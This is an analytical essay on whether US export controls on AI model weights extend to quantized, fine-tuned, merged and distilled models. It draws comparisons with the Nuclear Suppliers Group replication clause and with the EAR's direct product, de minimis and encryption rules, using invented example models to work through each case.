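# Do export controls on AI model weights extend to fine-tuned, quantized and distilled models?

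## Derived models and how export controls attach to them

Export controls are laws that require companies to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Governments have long applied them to weapons, nuclear equipment and advanced chips. In January 2025 the United States applied them for the first time to the weights of artificial intelligence models, the numbers a model learns in training, which largely determine what it can do. Weights are unusually easy to turn into a different file that does much the same job, and someone who can only put questions to a model can still train a new one on its answers. A government that controls the original model must therefore decide whether the controls also cover these derived models.

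The first control on weights came in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule issued in January 2025 by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that administers export controls on civilian and dual-use items. In May 2025 the head of BIS told enforcement staff not to apply the rule, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, but its provisions on weights were still in the published regulations in August 2026. In December 2026 Gayed (2026) reported a formal repeal in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter article. The repealing rule, in effect from 19 November 2026, kept controls on the chips that train models by restoring earlier licence requirements for advanced computing items and adding new ones, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues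 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains. The January 2025 rule is still relevant because it specified which derived models it covered.

### What a derived model takes from its original

A developer begins with an architecture, the arrangement of mathematical operations that turns an input into an output, and writes it in code. At that stage the outputs are meaningless. Training feeds data through the program and gradually adjusts its numerical weights until the outputs improve. Architectures are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, so most of a model's value is in its weights. BIS gave two further reasons for guarding them: a thief can copy them and send them anywhere instantly, and anyone who holds them can more easily remove the model's safeguards. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the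 Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At 16 bits each, they would fill about 5.6 terabytes.

The amount of training that went into a model is usually measured in arithmetic operations. For a simple layer with $N$ weights, BIS counts $2N$ operations to run one training example forwards and $4N$ to work backwards and correct the weights, so $D$ examples take $6ND$ operations. By this formula, training a model with a trillion weights on 50 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) takes $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations.

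Quantization stores the same weights with fewer bits. A 16-bit format can represent 65,536 values, while a 4-bit format can represent sixteen. In the simplest method, a program chooses a scale $s$ for each block of weights and replaces each weight $w$ with the whole number $q$ nearest to $w/s$, where $q$ runs from −8 to 7. The model then computes with $s \times q$ in place of $w$. If the scale is 0.01, a weight of 0.0372 becomes 4, and the model uses 0.04. The 5.6 terabytes shrink to about 1.4, plus a little for the scales. This takes no further training, though some methods run a small sample of text through the model to choose better scales. Nobody can reverse the rounding exactly, and the new file's checksum will not match the old one, but each weight in the copy still approximates the weight in the same position in the original.

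Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new examples, such as legal documents, computer code, or answers to requests that the original would refuse. In full fine-tuning, every weight may change, usually by a small amount. Another method needs fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a small *adapter* beside them. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves a layer's table of weights $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables, $B$ and $A$, so the layer uses $W + BA$. If $W$ measures 8,192 by 8,192, it holds 67 million numbers. If $B$ measures 8,192 by 16 and $A$ measures 16 by 8,192, the adapter holds 262,144 numbers, or about 0.4 percent as many.

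The owner can merge the adapter into the original model's weights and ship one file, or send the adapter alone. An adapter sent alone is awkward to control because it contains none of the original weights and is useless without them, yet a recipient who already has the original needs only this small file to obtain the fine-tuned model.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models that share an architecture, usually because they were all fine-tuned from the same base model. The simplest method takes a weighted average, $\alpha w_1 + (1-\alpha) w_2$, of the weights at each position. Another adds up the changes from each fine-tuning and applies the sum to the base model's weights. Both methods require no training and almost no computation. The merged model contains altered weights from every original model, and the person merging them chooses the proportions.

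With distillation the thing passed on is behaviour. One model, the student, trains to imitate another, the teacher. *KDFP* (2026), a paper on distillation methods, traces the technique to Bucilua and colleagues, who in 2006 used a large model to generate training data for a small one, and to Hinton and colleagues, who in 2015 trained students to match the teacher's full range of probabilities. A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary and then picking one. After the words "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give Canberra 0.90, Sydney 0.07 and Melbourne 0.02. A reader of the output sees only "Canberra". A student with access to the probabilities also gets the information that Sydney is a much better wrong answer than Lima. Training on them reduces the gap between the teacher's probabilities $p_t$ and the student's $p_s$, averaged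 over the $L$ positions in a text:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\sum_{v} p_{t,k}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{t,k}(v)}{p_{s,k}(v)}$$

Here $v$ runs over the vocabulary, and the sum is zero when the two models agree everywhere. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) uses this measure and describes it as a richer signal than text alone.

Researchers call this white-box distillation. It requires full access to the teacher's token probabilities or internal representations, according to *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that most frontier models do not expose the raw scores behind their probabilities, so white-box distillation of a closed model is mostly limited to the developer and anyone who has obtained the weights.

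Outsiders are limited to black-box distillation, which uses only the teacher's outputs. They collect prompts, record the teacher's written replies, and fine-tune the student to make those replies more probable. An ordinary customer account is enough to collect the replies. *SODA* (2026) gives the standard loss as the average of $-\log q(y \mid x)$, where $q(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's reply $y$ given the prompt $x$. The student can differ from the teacher in size and architecture and need not share any weights with it.

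Few student models are trained from scratch, however. Alpaca and Vicuna, two early models that *KDFP* cites as successes of the black-box method, were both built by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on text from OpenAI's models. A model can therefore derive its weights from one model and its behaviour from another, and a rule on derived models has to specify which of the two counts.

### The parts of an export control

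The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the main example below. Most of their working vocabulary appears in BIS's *Part 734*, which sets their scope.

American export controls rely on the Commerce Control List, which describes items by their technical features and gives each entry a number. The January 2025 rule created entry 4E091, for the weights of models trained with $10^{26}$ operations or more. The entry and its related provisions determine which destinations require a *licence*, or government permission for the transaction. Officials review applications under a stated policy, which can be as strict as a presumption of denial. Licence exceptions exempt some transactions. Items that fall under the EAR but match no entry are labelled EAR99.

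An *export* is any shipment or transmission out of the United States, including sending a weights file to a server abroad. A *re-export* is the movement of the item from one foreign country to another. A re-export may also need a US licence, as may a change of user within one foreign country.

An export can also occur without anything crossing a border. BIS defines the release of technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The definition excludes object code, the machine-readable form of software. Whether it covers weights therefore depends on how they are classified, and the January 2025 rule treated them as technology.

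A case from June 2026 shows how far a restriction on foreign nationals can go. The Commerce Department directed Anthropic to obtain licences before it provided its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, and it switched the models off for everybody, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. (Whether a person who merely queries a model from abroad receives an export at all is a separate legal dispute.)

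Published material is generally not subject to the EAR. BIS considers technology or software "published" when the public can obtain it with no restriction on sharing it further, and posting it on an open website is enough. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are therefore normally excluded. The exclusion is a policy choice and has exceptions. For example, files that let a machine tool produce a firearm's frame or receiver remain subject to the EAR even after someone has posted them online.

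### One original and five derived models

The rules that governments and researchers have proposed are easier to compare when applied to the same cases. The models below and their figures are invented. P's developer is in the United States, and S, T and G come from laboratories abroad.

| Model | How its maker produced it | Training operations | What it takes from P |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Trained from scratch; weights closed | 3×10²⁶ | (the original) |
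| Pq | Stored P's weights at 4 bits each | None beyond P's | P's weights, rounded |
| Pf | Fine-tuned P | 10²³ beyond P's | P's weights, altered |
| S | Trained a student, with 40 percent of the operations on P's unpublished outputs | 5×10²⁴ | P's behaviour |
| T | As for S, but with 4 percent | 5×10²⁴ | A little of P's behaviour |
| G | As for S, but on S's outputs in place of P's | 5×10²⁴ | P's behaviour at second hand |

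The fine-tuning that produced Pf took one three-thousandth of the computation used to train P, and training S took one-sixtieth. S's training included $2 \times 10^{24}$ operations on text generated by P, and T's included $2 \times 10^{23}$. Counting only their own training, S, T and G would all fall far below the threshold of entry 4E091.

### Listing, jurisdiction and proof

Arguments about whether a model like S "is controlled" often mix up three matters that need separate answers.

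One is listing, which depends on whether the derived model fits the description of an entry. S is not on the list if the entry's drafters counted only a model's own training operations, but it may be if they also counted the training of the models that supplied S's data.

Jurisdiction concerns whether the controlling state has any legal authority over the item. BIS warns against confusing jurisdiction with a licence requirement, since an item can be subject to the EAR and still need no licence. The United States claims jurisdiction over everything within its territory, American-origin items wherever they are, foreign-made items that contain enough controlled American content, and certain foreign-made items produced directly with American technology, software or equipment.

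An exact copy of P on a server in Brazil is clearly an American-origin item. The status of Pq or Pf is less clear if an engineer made it in Brazil, and S is harder still to classify because no part of the file came from the United States. Whether a model matches a control-list entry is also a separate question from whether it falls under American jurisdiction. A model trained abroad with $10^{27}$ operations and no American inputs would fit the wording of entry 4E091 but fall outside American jurisdiction. The EAR does apply to a small closed model trained in California, but such a model matches no entry and can go to most destinations without a licence.

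Someone who holds both P and Pq can prove the link between them by comparing their weights, which show that one is a rounded version of the other. That comparison doesn't work for S, so an investigator would have to rely on P's query logs, similarities between the two models' answers, or people who worked on the project. The makers of G may never have sent P a prompt and may not know that S learned from P. These gaps in evidence weaken a rule that bases listing or jurisdiction on a model's ancestry, but not one that looks only at the finished model's own properties.

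If P is controlled, regulators could treat the models derived from it in five main ways. Control by descent, as in nuclear supply agreements, would apply P's restrictions to any model made from P or with its help. Rules on direct products and incorporated content would cover a foreign model only if its maker produced it directly with specified American technology, software or equipment, or built enough controlled American content into it. A rule that counts the ancestor's training compute would add the operations used to train P to a student model's own total if a large enough part of the student's training came from P. Judging each model afresh would mean applying the same test to S as to any other new model, regardless of ancestry. Action against extraction would pursue the people who took P's capabilities without permission and leave the derived model uncontrolled.

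## Controls that follow descent, as in nuclear supply

Under a descent rule, anything built from a controlled item stays under the same controls. The best argument for this rule is that copying takes far less work than inventing. An engineer who holds P's weights can make Pq in hours, without repeating any of P's training. If P's restrictions did not apply to Pq, a company could escape them by rounding P's weights. A descent rule prevents this without requiring officials to measure each copy's capabilities. The supplier can also settle the terms before the transfer, while it can still refuse the sale.

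Governments that export nuclear equipment accepted this argument in the 1970s. They worried most about enrichment plants, which raise the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Both kinds of plant can serve power stations, but they can also make material for bombs. A country that buys one also gets drawings, trained staff and operating experience, and its engineers may then be able to build another. If international inspectors may enter only the plant the country bought, the copy can make weapons material without being inspected.

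### Three sales in the 1970s

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The next year, the main nuclear exporting countries began meeting to agree on common conditions of sale, and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. At the time, France was selling reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. West Germany had agreed to supply Brazil with power reactors, a reprocessing plant, and an enrichment plant using the jet-nozzle process, which separates isotopes by forcing gas around a tight curve.

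For each sale, the two governments signed a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1975 or 1976. Safeguards are the inspections and material accounting the agency uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. These agreements covered the plants on order and any plants the buyer might later build with the technology it had received. An inspector could rarely prove whose technology a later plant used, so the negotiators agreed that a plant of the same kind would be presumed a copy if it started up within a set period. Accounts of the agreements usually give the period as twenty years, and the suppliers adopted that figure as a minimum in their common guidelines of 1978.

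None of the three sales tested the presumption. South Korea dropped its plant in early 1976 under American pressure, France withdrew from the Pakistani contract in 1978, and Brazil never got the nozzle process to work on an industrial scale. Brazil's navy did learn to enrich uranium, in a secret programme that the government announced in 1987, but it used gas centrifuges, which a presumption about nozzle plants could not cover.

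### The replication clause

The suppliers' first common text appeared in February 1978 in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978). It sets out policies that each government promised to follow, but it is not binding as a treaty. Paragraph 6 deals with copies.

Its opening clause, 6(a), extends three conditions of supply to certain plants that the supplier did not build. The recipient's government must rule out any use for nuclear explosives, guard the plant physically, and accept IAEA safeguards there. The clause covers plants for reprocessing, enrichment or making heavy water (used in some reactors that can produce plutonium), if they use technology "directly transferred by the supplier or derived from transferred facilities". Drawings that the supplier handed over are directly transferred. If the recipient's engineers measure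 a plant they bought and draw up their own plans, the technology is derived from the transferred plant. Technology is also derived if they work it out from a *major critical component*, such as a centrifuge assembly or the barrier in a gaseous diffusion plant. The clause sets no minimum share, so it applies even if only a tenth of a plant's design came from the supplier.

An annex limits "technology" to technical data in physical form that the supplying country has designated as important. It excludes data in published books and periodicals, and anything already available internationally without restrictions on sharing it further. The annex also stops a supplier from avoiding the rules by shipping a plant in pieces. If the list names no critical component for a type of plant, sending a significant fraction of the essential items together with the know-how counts as transferring the plant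 itself.

Clause 6(b) requires the recipient state to give two undertakings before the supplier transfers anything. One is to accept safeguards on any plant "of the same type" that it builds during an agreed period. Under the annex, plants are of the same type if they use the same physical or chemical process. It lists eight processes, including the gas centrifuge, gaseous diffusion, the jet nozzle, and reprocessing by solvent extraction. A state that has received centrifuge technology must therefore accept safeguards on any other centrifuge plant it builds in that period, however different the machines are. The suppliers said they would take a similar approach to processes not on the list.

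The agreed period lasts at least twenty years from the day the transferred plant first operates. During that period, there is a "conclusive presumption" that any plant of the same type uses transferred technology. The recipient cannot rebut it, even by proving that its own engineers designed the plant from scratch. The period restarts whenever a plant of the same type built after the transfer first operates. If the original plant starts up in 1980 and a second one in 1995, the presumption lasts until at least 2015, and a third plant in 2010 would extend it to at least 2030.

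The other undertaking has no time limit. The recipient must keep a safeguards agreement in force for any plant that it identifies, or that the supplier identifies "in consultation with the recipient", as using the transferred technology. The guidelines give the IAEA no power to identify a replica on its own. Once the agreed period is over, a supplier can still identify a plant as a copy, but it can no longer rely on the presumption and must persuade the recipient or produce evidence.

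In letters sent with the 1978 text, Belgium, Japan and Switzerland said they did not yet have the laws to fully implement the technology rules.

### Produced material and derived items

Paragraph 6 was the most elaborate descent rule in the guidelines, and some of the others remain now that it is gone. One of them covers weapons-usable material. A country might buy a reactor, fuel it with its own uranium and run it with its own staff, so that the plutonium formed in the fuel never belonged to the supplier. The guidelines still say that suppliers should, where practicable, include a term in the sale requiring both governments to agree on how the recipient reprocesses, stores, alters, uses or transfers any weapons-usable material involved.

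Another rule lets a recipient pass on a listed item only if the next recipient gives the assurances that the supplier originally required. The 1978 text applied this rule to the transferred goods, to listed items that come from a transferred plant, and to listed items that the recipient made "with the help of equipment or technology originally transferred". *With the help of* is much broader than *utilizing* and covers a product that contains nothing from the supplier, provided the supplier's equipment or knowledge contributed to making it. Because each new holder has to give the same assurances, the conditions can continue through any number of transfers.

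A later rule covers the return of goods. Under the IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (2006), if the agency can no longer apply safeguards, the supplier and the recipient should work out other means of verification. A recipient that refuses them should let the supplier take back "transferred and derived trigger list items" (the trigger list names the goods to which the guidelines apply). This rule is hard to apply to files because a laboratory that returns a copy of Pf may keep others, whereas a country that ships back a centrifuge no longer has it. The equivalent for a model would be deletion, and the supplier would need some way to confirm it.

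### Why the suppliers dropped the clause

In 1978, the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Poland argued in their own letters that a country receiving listed items should accept safeguards on all of its nuclear activities, rather than plant by plant. In 1992, the suppliers made safeguards on all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities a condition of supply, with narrow exceptions for the safety of existing plants and for agreements made on or before 3 April of that year. Paragraph 6 and its presumption remained in the guidelines alongside the new condition, and were still in the IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (2000).

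They disappeared in the next revision, which the IAEA's index of *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* dates to 16 January 2002. In a note of August 2001, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication from the Permanent Mission of Norway* (2002), Norway listed the deletion of paragraph 6 and its annex among the steps taken to remove "obsolete paragraphs". Norway gave no further reason, but the most likely one is full safeguards. In a country where inspectors account for all the nuclear material in peaceful use, they must cover a new enrichment plant whether or not its designers copied a foreign one.

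The suppliers relied on descent when they had no condition that covered every plant in a recipient country. Some years after they adopted one, they gave up the general descent rule. The nearest counterpart to that condition for AI would be to examine every sufficiently capable model on its own properties, and no government has agreed to submit all its models to such a regime.

The idea of the same type survived in one provision. Under the IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (2003), a recipient needs the supplier's consent to transfer enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water plants of the same type, or equipment for them, if they derive from items the supplier originally transferred. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023) still contains that provision, along with the rules on produced material, resale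 and return. The conclusive presumption is gone, so a supplier that claims this right of consent has to establish the derivation.

### Supplying plants that the buyer cannot copy

In 2011 the suppliers tightened the rules for enrichment and reprocessing transfers. The main amendment ruled out these transfers to any country outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty or in breach of it, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines for the export of sensitive technologies* (2011). The text the IAEA (2011) circulated that July also requires an agreement between the supplying and receiving governments that includes "effective safeguards in perpetuity".

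The same reform changed how suppliers deal with copies of enrichment plants. The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Czech Republic* (2013) sets out the terms. Suppliers should avoid, as far as practicable, transferring the design and manufacturing knowledge behind any enrichment technology that had worked on a significant scale by the end of 2008. They should also seek the recipient's agreement to conditions that "do not permit or enable replication" of the plant. The buyer still receives what it needs to install the plant safely and satisfy its regulators. Under this arrangement, which the industry calls black-box supply, the customer operates centrifuges that it cannot open or manufacture.

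Partners in a joint enterprise have more freedom with newer technologies, which they may develop together without the black-box terms until they are ready to deploy a prototype. Controls still follow descent to some extent, because the recipient should make a legally binding promise not to enrich uranium above 20 percent in the supplied plant or any other plant based on the same technology. The older text allowed higher enrichment with the supplier's consent, but the newer one does not.

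AI companies already practise a kind of black-box supply. A developer that keeps P's weights on its own servers and sells only the answers gives customers nothing to quantize or fine-tune, so no customer can make Pq or Pf unless the developer offers that as a service or someone steals the weights. Black-box supply does much less to prevent S, which learned from P's answers. Every answer sold reveals some of P's behaviour, whereas enriched uranium from a sealed plant reveals very little about how to build a centrifuge.

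### Westinghouse and the APR1400

Without a presumption, an argument about descent can go on for years without being settled. Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP) and its parent company KEPCO sell the APR1400, a large South Korean power reactor, abroad. Its design goes back to the System 80 reactors of the American firm Combustion Engineering, which licensed its technology to South Korea in 1987. Westinghouse acquired that firm's nuclear business in 2000. By then Korean engineers had spent more than a decade building and modifying the design, and they later replaced components they had bought from the United States.

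In October 2022, while competing with KHNP for contracts in Poland and the Czech Republic, Westinghouse sued both Korean companies in a federal court in Washington. It argued that the APR1400 still contained American technology, and that the companies therefore needed permission from the US Department of Energy to transfer it to another country. KHNP replied that it had developed the reactor independently. It had also tried to notify the Department of the Czech bid, but officials returned the papers because the rules require an American company to file, which in practice meant KHNP needed Westinghouse's cooperation.

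The court dismissed the case in September 2023. It held that only the US Attorney General could enforce the law, so it never decided whether the APR1400 descended from American technology in the relevant sense. Westinghouse appealed, and a separate arbitration over the licence continued. In January 2025 the companies announced a settlement and kept its terms confidential. In August 2025 Korean newspapers reported that KHNP had agreed to buy about $650 million of goods and services from Westinghouse for each reactor it exported, and to pay about $175 million more in licence fees.

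Paragraph 6 could not have helped, because it never covered power reactors. The dispute shows that a descent rule can be hard to enforce with ordinary evidence. The parties had a signed licence, a known date of transfer and decades of engineering records, much more than anyone is likely to have for S or G, and the dispute still ended in a private bargain. It also shows how a company can use a security rule as leverage over a rival. If models derived from P needed a licence because of their ancestry, P's developer would have a commercial reason to allege descent, regardless of the risk the model posed.

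### What the clause would do to the five models

To apply paragraph 6 to models, suppose the United States allows a company in another country to hold P's weights after that country's government signs an undertaking copied from the 1978 text. The makers of all five derived models work in that country. The table shows the status each model would have under the undertaking.

| Model | If the supplier must show descent | Under a conclusive same-type presumption |
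|---|---|---|
| Pq | Covered, since it consists of P's weights in rounded form | Covered |
| Pf | Covered, since it consists of P's weights in altered form | Covered |
| S | Covered if "derived" includes learning from outputs, which the supplier must also prove | Covered without proof |
| T | As for S, since the clause sets no minimum share | Covered without proof |
| G | Covered only if descent passes through S | Covered, even if its makers have never used P |

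The clause would clearly cover Pq and Pf in either column, because they resemble a plant built from the supplier's drawings. It is less clear whether the wording of 6(a) covers S. Its makers had P's answers but no part of its design, so they are more like a customer who has bought enriched uranium than one who has copied a centrifuge. The looser phrase from the resale rule, "with the help of", would cover S, because its makers plainly used P. But it would also cover T, although only 4 percent of T's training operations used text from P, and even a student model with a thousandth of that share. Nuclear suppliers never needed to set a minimum amount of help, because hardly anyone builds an enrichment plant with only trivial help from abroad.

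Another difficulty with the presumption is deciding what counts as the same type. The eight nuclear processes rest on different physics, and switching from one to another may take a country years. Nearly all large language models share one broad architecture, the transformer. If that is the type, the undertaking covers nearly every language model that the country's laboratories build for twenty years. If the type is P's exact arrangement of layers, Pq and Pf are still covered, but the makers of S can avoid the undertaking by choosing a different number of layers. A regulator could instead define the type by the number of training operations or by measured ability, but then coverage would depend mostly on the threshold, when the clause was meant to make it depend on ancestry.

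### Plants, models and consent

The nuclear clause was workable partly because enrichment plants are few and hard to build unnoticed. Only a small number of countries have ever run one, and each plant takes years to build and needs specialised equipment that other governments watch for. Training some derived models also leaves a visible trace. At 4×10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, a plausible sustained rate for an Nvidia H100, training S takes a thousand chips about five months. Pf needs a hundred chips for a month, which many universities could manage. Pq needs a single machine for a few hours, and its maker can copy the result to a thousand others the same day. The models closest to P are the easiest to conceal, and they are also the ones the clause most clearly covers.

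More seriously, the clause would bind only states that agree to it. Paragraph 6 bound a state because its government had signed an undertaking to obtain a plant. It did not bind anyone who took the technology without asking. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan carried centrifuge designs out of the Netherlands, and Pakistan built its enrichment plant at Kahuta from them. The plant descended from European technology by ordinary standards, but Pakistan had made no promise to the countries that owned the technology, and the plant stayed outside safeguards. A laboratory that trains S through ordinary customer accounts is in a similar position. Its government has received nothing from the United States and promised nothing, and the terms of service that the laboratory accepted do not bind a state. The clause would therefore suit licensed transfers of weights between governments that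 trust each other, but would miss most of the cases that worry American officials.

Technical tests of ancestry may be weak, but supporters of a descent rule can fairly reply that the presumption in paragraph 6 was designed to get around the same weakness. An official applying it needs to know only where a plant is, when it started up and which process it uses. For S, an official could likewise ignore P's query logs and the resemblance between the two models' answers, and ask only which country S came from, when its makers finished it and whether it is of the same type as P. Governments could write such an undertaking into any agreement that gives a country access to controlled weights, and replace the renewing twenty-year period with a much shorter one.

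A conclusive presumption of descent would remove the burden of proof, but it would probably be wrong more often for models than for nuclear plants. In 1976 Pakistan had no reprocessing industry, so if a solvent-extraction plant had opened there ten years after France supplied one, its builders would very probably have drawn on the French design. A country able to train S is likely to have several laboratories that already train models. If they released forty large models in a year and three had learned from P, the presumption would be wrong about the other thirty-seven. Nuclear suppliers could also tolerate mistakes more easily, because a plant wrongly presumed to be a copy had to admit inspectors but could go on operating. A model wrongly presumed to descend from P might need an export licence that officials intend to refuse.

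A rebuttable presumption would reduce errors. The law could treat a model as derived from P unless its maker produced training records showing otherwise, which would at least put the burden of proof on the party that holds the evidence. The makers of an independent model could meet that burden by documenting where their data came from. The makers of G would find it harder even acting in good faith, since they could hand over every record they have and still not know what S had learned from.

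## Controls that follow direct products and incorporated content

The nuclear clause bound a country only if its government had signed an undertaking, but American export law can apply without a foreign government's agreement. Under the direct product rule and the de minimis rule, the EAR cover some items that foreign companies make entirely abroad, because of the American technology, software or parts behind them. Both rules are decades older than any control on weights, and both are narrower than a pure descent rule. The direct product rule requires the item to be a close result of the American input, and the de minimis rule requires it to still contain a good deal of that input. One could therefore argue that the United States needs no new doctrine of inheritance for models, since its general rules already extend controls to derived items for a step or two.

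### What counts as an immediate product

BIS defines a direct product as the "immediate product", including processes and services, made directly by using technology or software. If a Korean company builds a radar from American drawings, the radar is a direct product of the drawings, but a weather forecast based on the radar's measurements is not.

A direct product falls under American jurisdiction only if it meets the conditions of at least one version of the direct product rule. In August 2026 the regulations contained thirteen versions, which BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* sets out. Each specifies the American input, and most also specify the kind of product and where it is going or who will receive it. The general national security version requires the input to be technology or software for which the exporter needs the recipient's written assurance, a promise about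 where the technology and its products may go. The product must itself be on the control list for national security reasons, and its destination must be under an American embargo or in a group of countries that includes China, Russia and Vietnam. If the Korean company sells its radar to France, this version does not apply.

The rule also covers items made in a foreign plant if the plant, or a *major component* of it, is itself a direct product of specified American technology. Suppose a Japanese firm uses American technology to build a chip-etching machine, and a factory in Taiwan installs it. The factory's chips can then meet the test even if their designers used nothing American. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, and BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product Rules* (2022) treats equipment as essential if it is used in any stage of production. One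 tester at the end of the line may therefore be enough for the rule to cover everything the factory makes.

### From a gas pipeline to supercomputers

The rule has expanded mostly in response to particular disputes. In December 1981, after Poland's government imposed martial law, the Reagan administration stopped American companies from supplying oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, which was building a pipeline to Western Europe. In June 1982 it extended the ban to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to independent European manufacturers that made turbines and compressors under American licences. The ban applied even where the technology had left the United States years earlier and the manufacturer had already signed its Soviet contract. European governments told their companies to deliver anyway, and the administration lifted the ban that November.

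In 2020 BIS aimed the rule at a single customer, the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. A version issued in May covered Huawei-designed chips that foreign factories made with specified American technology or equipment derived from it. In August BIS dropped the condition about Huawei's designs. The seller of an ordinary foreign chip now needed a licence if the chip came from such a factory and Huawei was a party to the sale. The chip did not have to appear on the control list, because coverage depended on Huawei's involvement instead of the kind of technical description used in the national security version.

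The chip rules of October 2022 added versions of the foreign direct product rule based on performance and use. One covers foreign-made chips and computers above certain performance levels. Another covers any item made with the specified technology if the seller knows that it will help to build or run a supercomputer in China. The rules define a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion high-precision operations a second within a set volume. BIS also placed restrictions similar to Huawei's on another group of Chinese organisations.

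None of these changes redefined "immediate product". BIS widened the rule by adding inputs, products, customers and uses, and used the plant test when it wanted to reach one step further.

### Counting American content

The de minimis rule (from the Latin for "about very small things") leaves jurisdiction over a foreign product to other governments if its American content is small enough. The maker divides the value of the controlled American content by the value of the whole product:

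$$\text{American share} = 100 \times \frac{V_{\text{controlled US content}}}{V_{\text{foreign product}}}$$

The limit on controlled American content is 25 percent for most destinations and 10 percent for those under the strictest embargoes, such as Cuba and Iran. A product exactly at the limit is still exempt. American content generally counts as controlled only if sending it by itself to the same destination would require a licence. The same program can therefore have a high share of controlled content when its maker ships it to China and none when it goes to France.

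Software counts as part of a foreign product if the product cannot function without it, the seller customarily includes it, and it is exported with the product. Source code and technology used to design or produce foreign goods or software do not count as incorporated in them. A Swedish company that consulted an American design manual while writing its own program has not incorporated the manual's technology, although the program may be a direct product of that technology.

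The wording is looser for technology, where the calculation covers foreign technology "commingled with or drawn from" American technology. In guidance for a group of destinations that includes China and Russia, BIS says that American technology keeps its origin when someone abroad redraws, uses or consults it. New technical data based on it remain under the EAR unless the American share is below the limit. Before relying on the limit for technology, a company must send BIS a report explaining its valuation and wait thirty days in case officials object.

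Suppose a German company pays $600,000 for the right to include an American simulation library in its engineering program. The library is the program's only American component, and sending it to Vietnam or Cuba would require a licence. The company has orders for 1,000 copies at $2,000 each and forecasts another 1,000. The regulations allow makers of foreign software to count estimated future sales, so the program is worth $4 million and the library makes up 15 percent of it. The company can send the program to Vietnam without US permission, but a sale to Cuba is subject to the EAR. If the company can justify a forecast of 2,000 copies on top of its orders, the program is worth $6 million, the library's share falls to 10 percent, and the Cuban sale is exempt too, even though the code hasn't changed.

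Some items are controlled however little American content they contain. They include foreign encryption technology that incorporates American encryption technology, several kinds of jet-engine technology, and certain chipmaking machines that contain American chips. The August 2026 text does not include model weights among these items, although their entry, 4E091, was still in print.

### Encryption, the nearest software precedent

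In the late 1990s the United States treated strong encryption much as it might now treat weights, as software that anyone can copy, with both civilian and intelligence uses. Until October 2000 its licensing policy placed every product developed with American encryption items under the EAR, however small their contribution. The Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, removed this rule in *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) and allowed some encryption components to qualify for the de minimis calculation after a review. The European Union had just relaxed its controls, and the bureau wanted to keep American companies from losing business. Companies commenting on an earlier version of the regulations had complained that it was too complex and asked for the same relief.

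Products can still inherit controls in a narrower set of cases, depending on how the code left the United States. BIS's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)* allows a private company headquartered in one of a list of friendly countries to receive American encryption items for its own product development without a prior review, on the condition that everything it produces or develops with them is subject to the EAR. The company may have to submit a new product for classification before selling it to outsiders. The same condition applies to American companies' foreign subsidiaries.

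Another provision lets foreign companies re-export products developed with or containing American encryption source code without a new review. The American code must already have been through the required classification or reporting, and the product's maker must not have changed its "cryptographic functionality". Changing the algorithm can require a new classification, but a patch or a new product name does not.

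Regulators could adapt this arrangement to weights fairly easily. An allied company could receive P on the condition that anything it developed with P stayed under the EAR, and could then pass on versions that kept P's controlled abilities unchanged. Pq would almost certainly qualify. A Pf that drafts legal documents might qualify, but one trained to find software vulnerabilities would need a new review. Regulators would have difficulty defining what counts as a change, because an encryption algorithm has a name and a key length, whereas fine-tuning a model for one task can alter how it performs at others. The arrangement would also not cover S, because its makers never received P on that condition.

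### The rules applied to the five models

If a closed American model matches no entry on the control list, it generally does not count as controlled content outside the embargoed destinations, so few controls would carry over to a foreign model derived from it. Suppose instead that the United States lists P as technology, as the January 2025 rule did, that the makers of all five derived models work abroad, and that the makers of Pq and Pf received P's weights under a licence. The table shows how the two general rules would probably apply. A model with a yes in the middle column would still have to be checked against the tests for product, destination and customer.

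| Model | Is it a direct product of P? | Does it contain P? |
|---|---|---|
| Pq | The question hardly arises, since it is P in another format | Yes, almost entirely |
| Pf | Probably | Yes, though its American share depends on the valuation |
| S | Doubtful, since its makers trained it on P's answers | Probably not |
| T | As doubtful as S, since the definition sets no minimum share | Probably not |
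| G | No, unless S counts as part of a plant | No |

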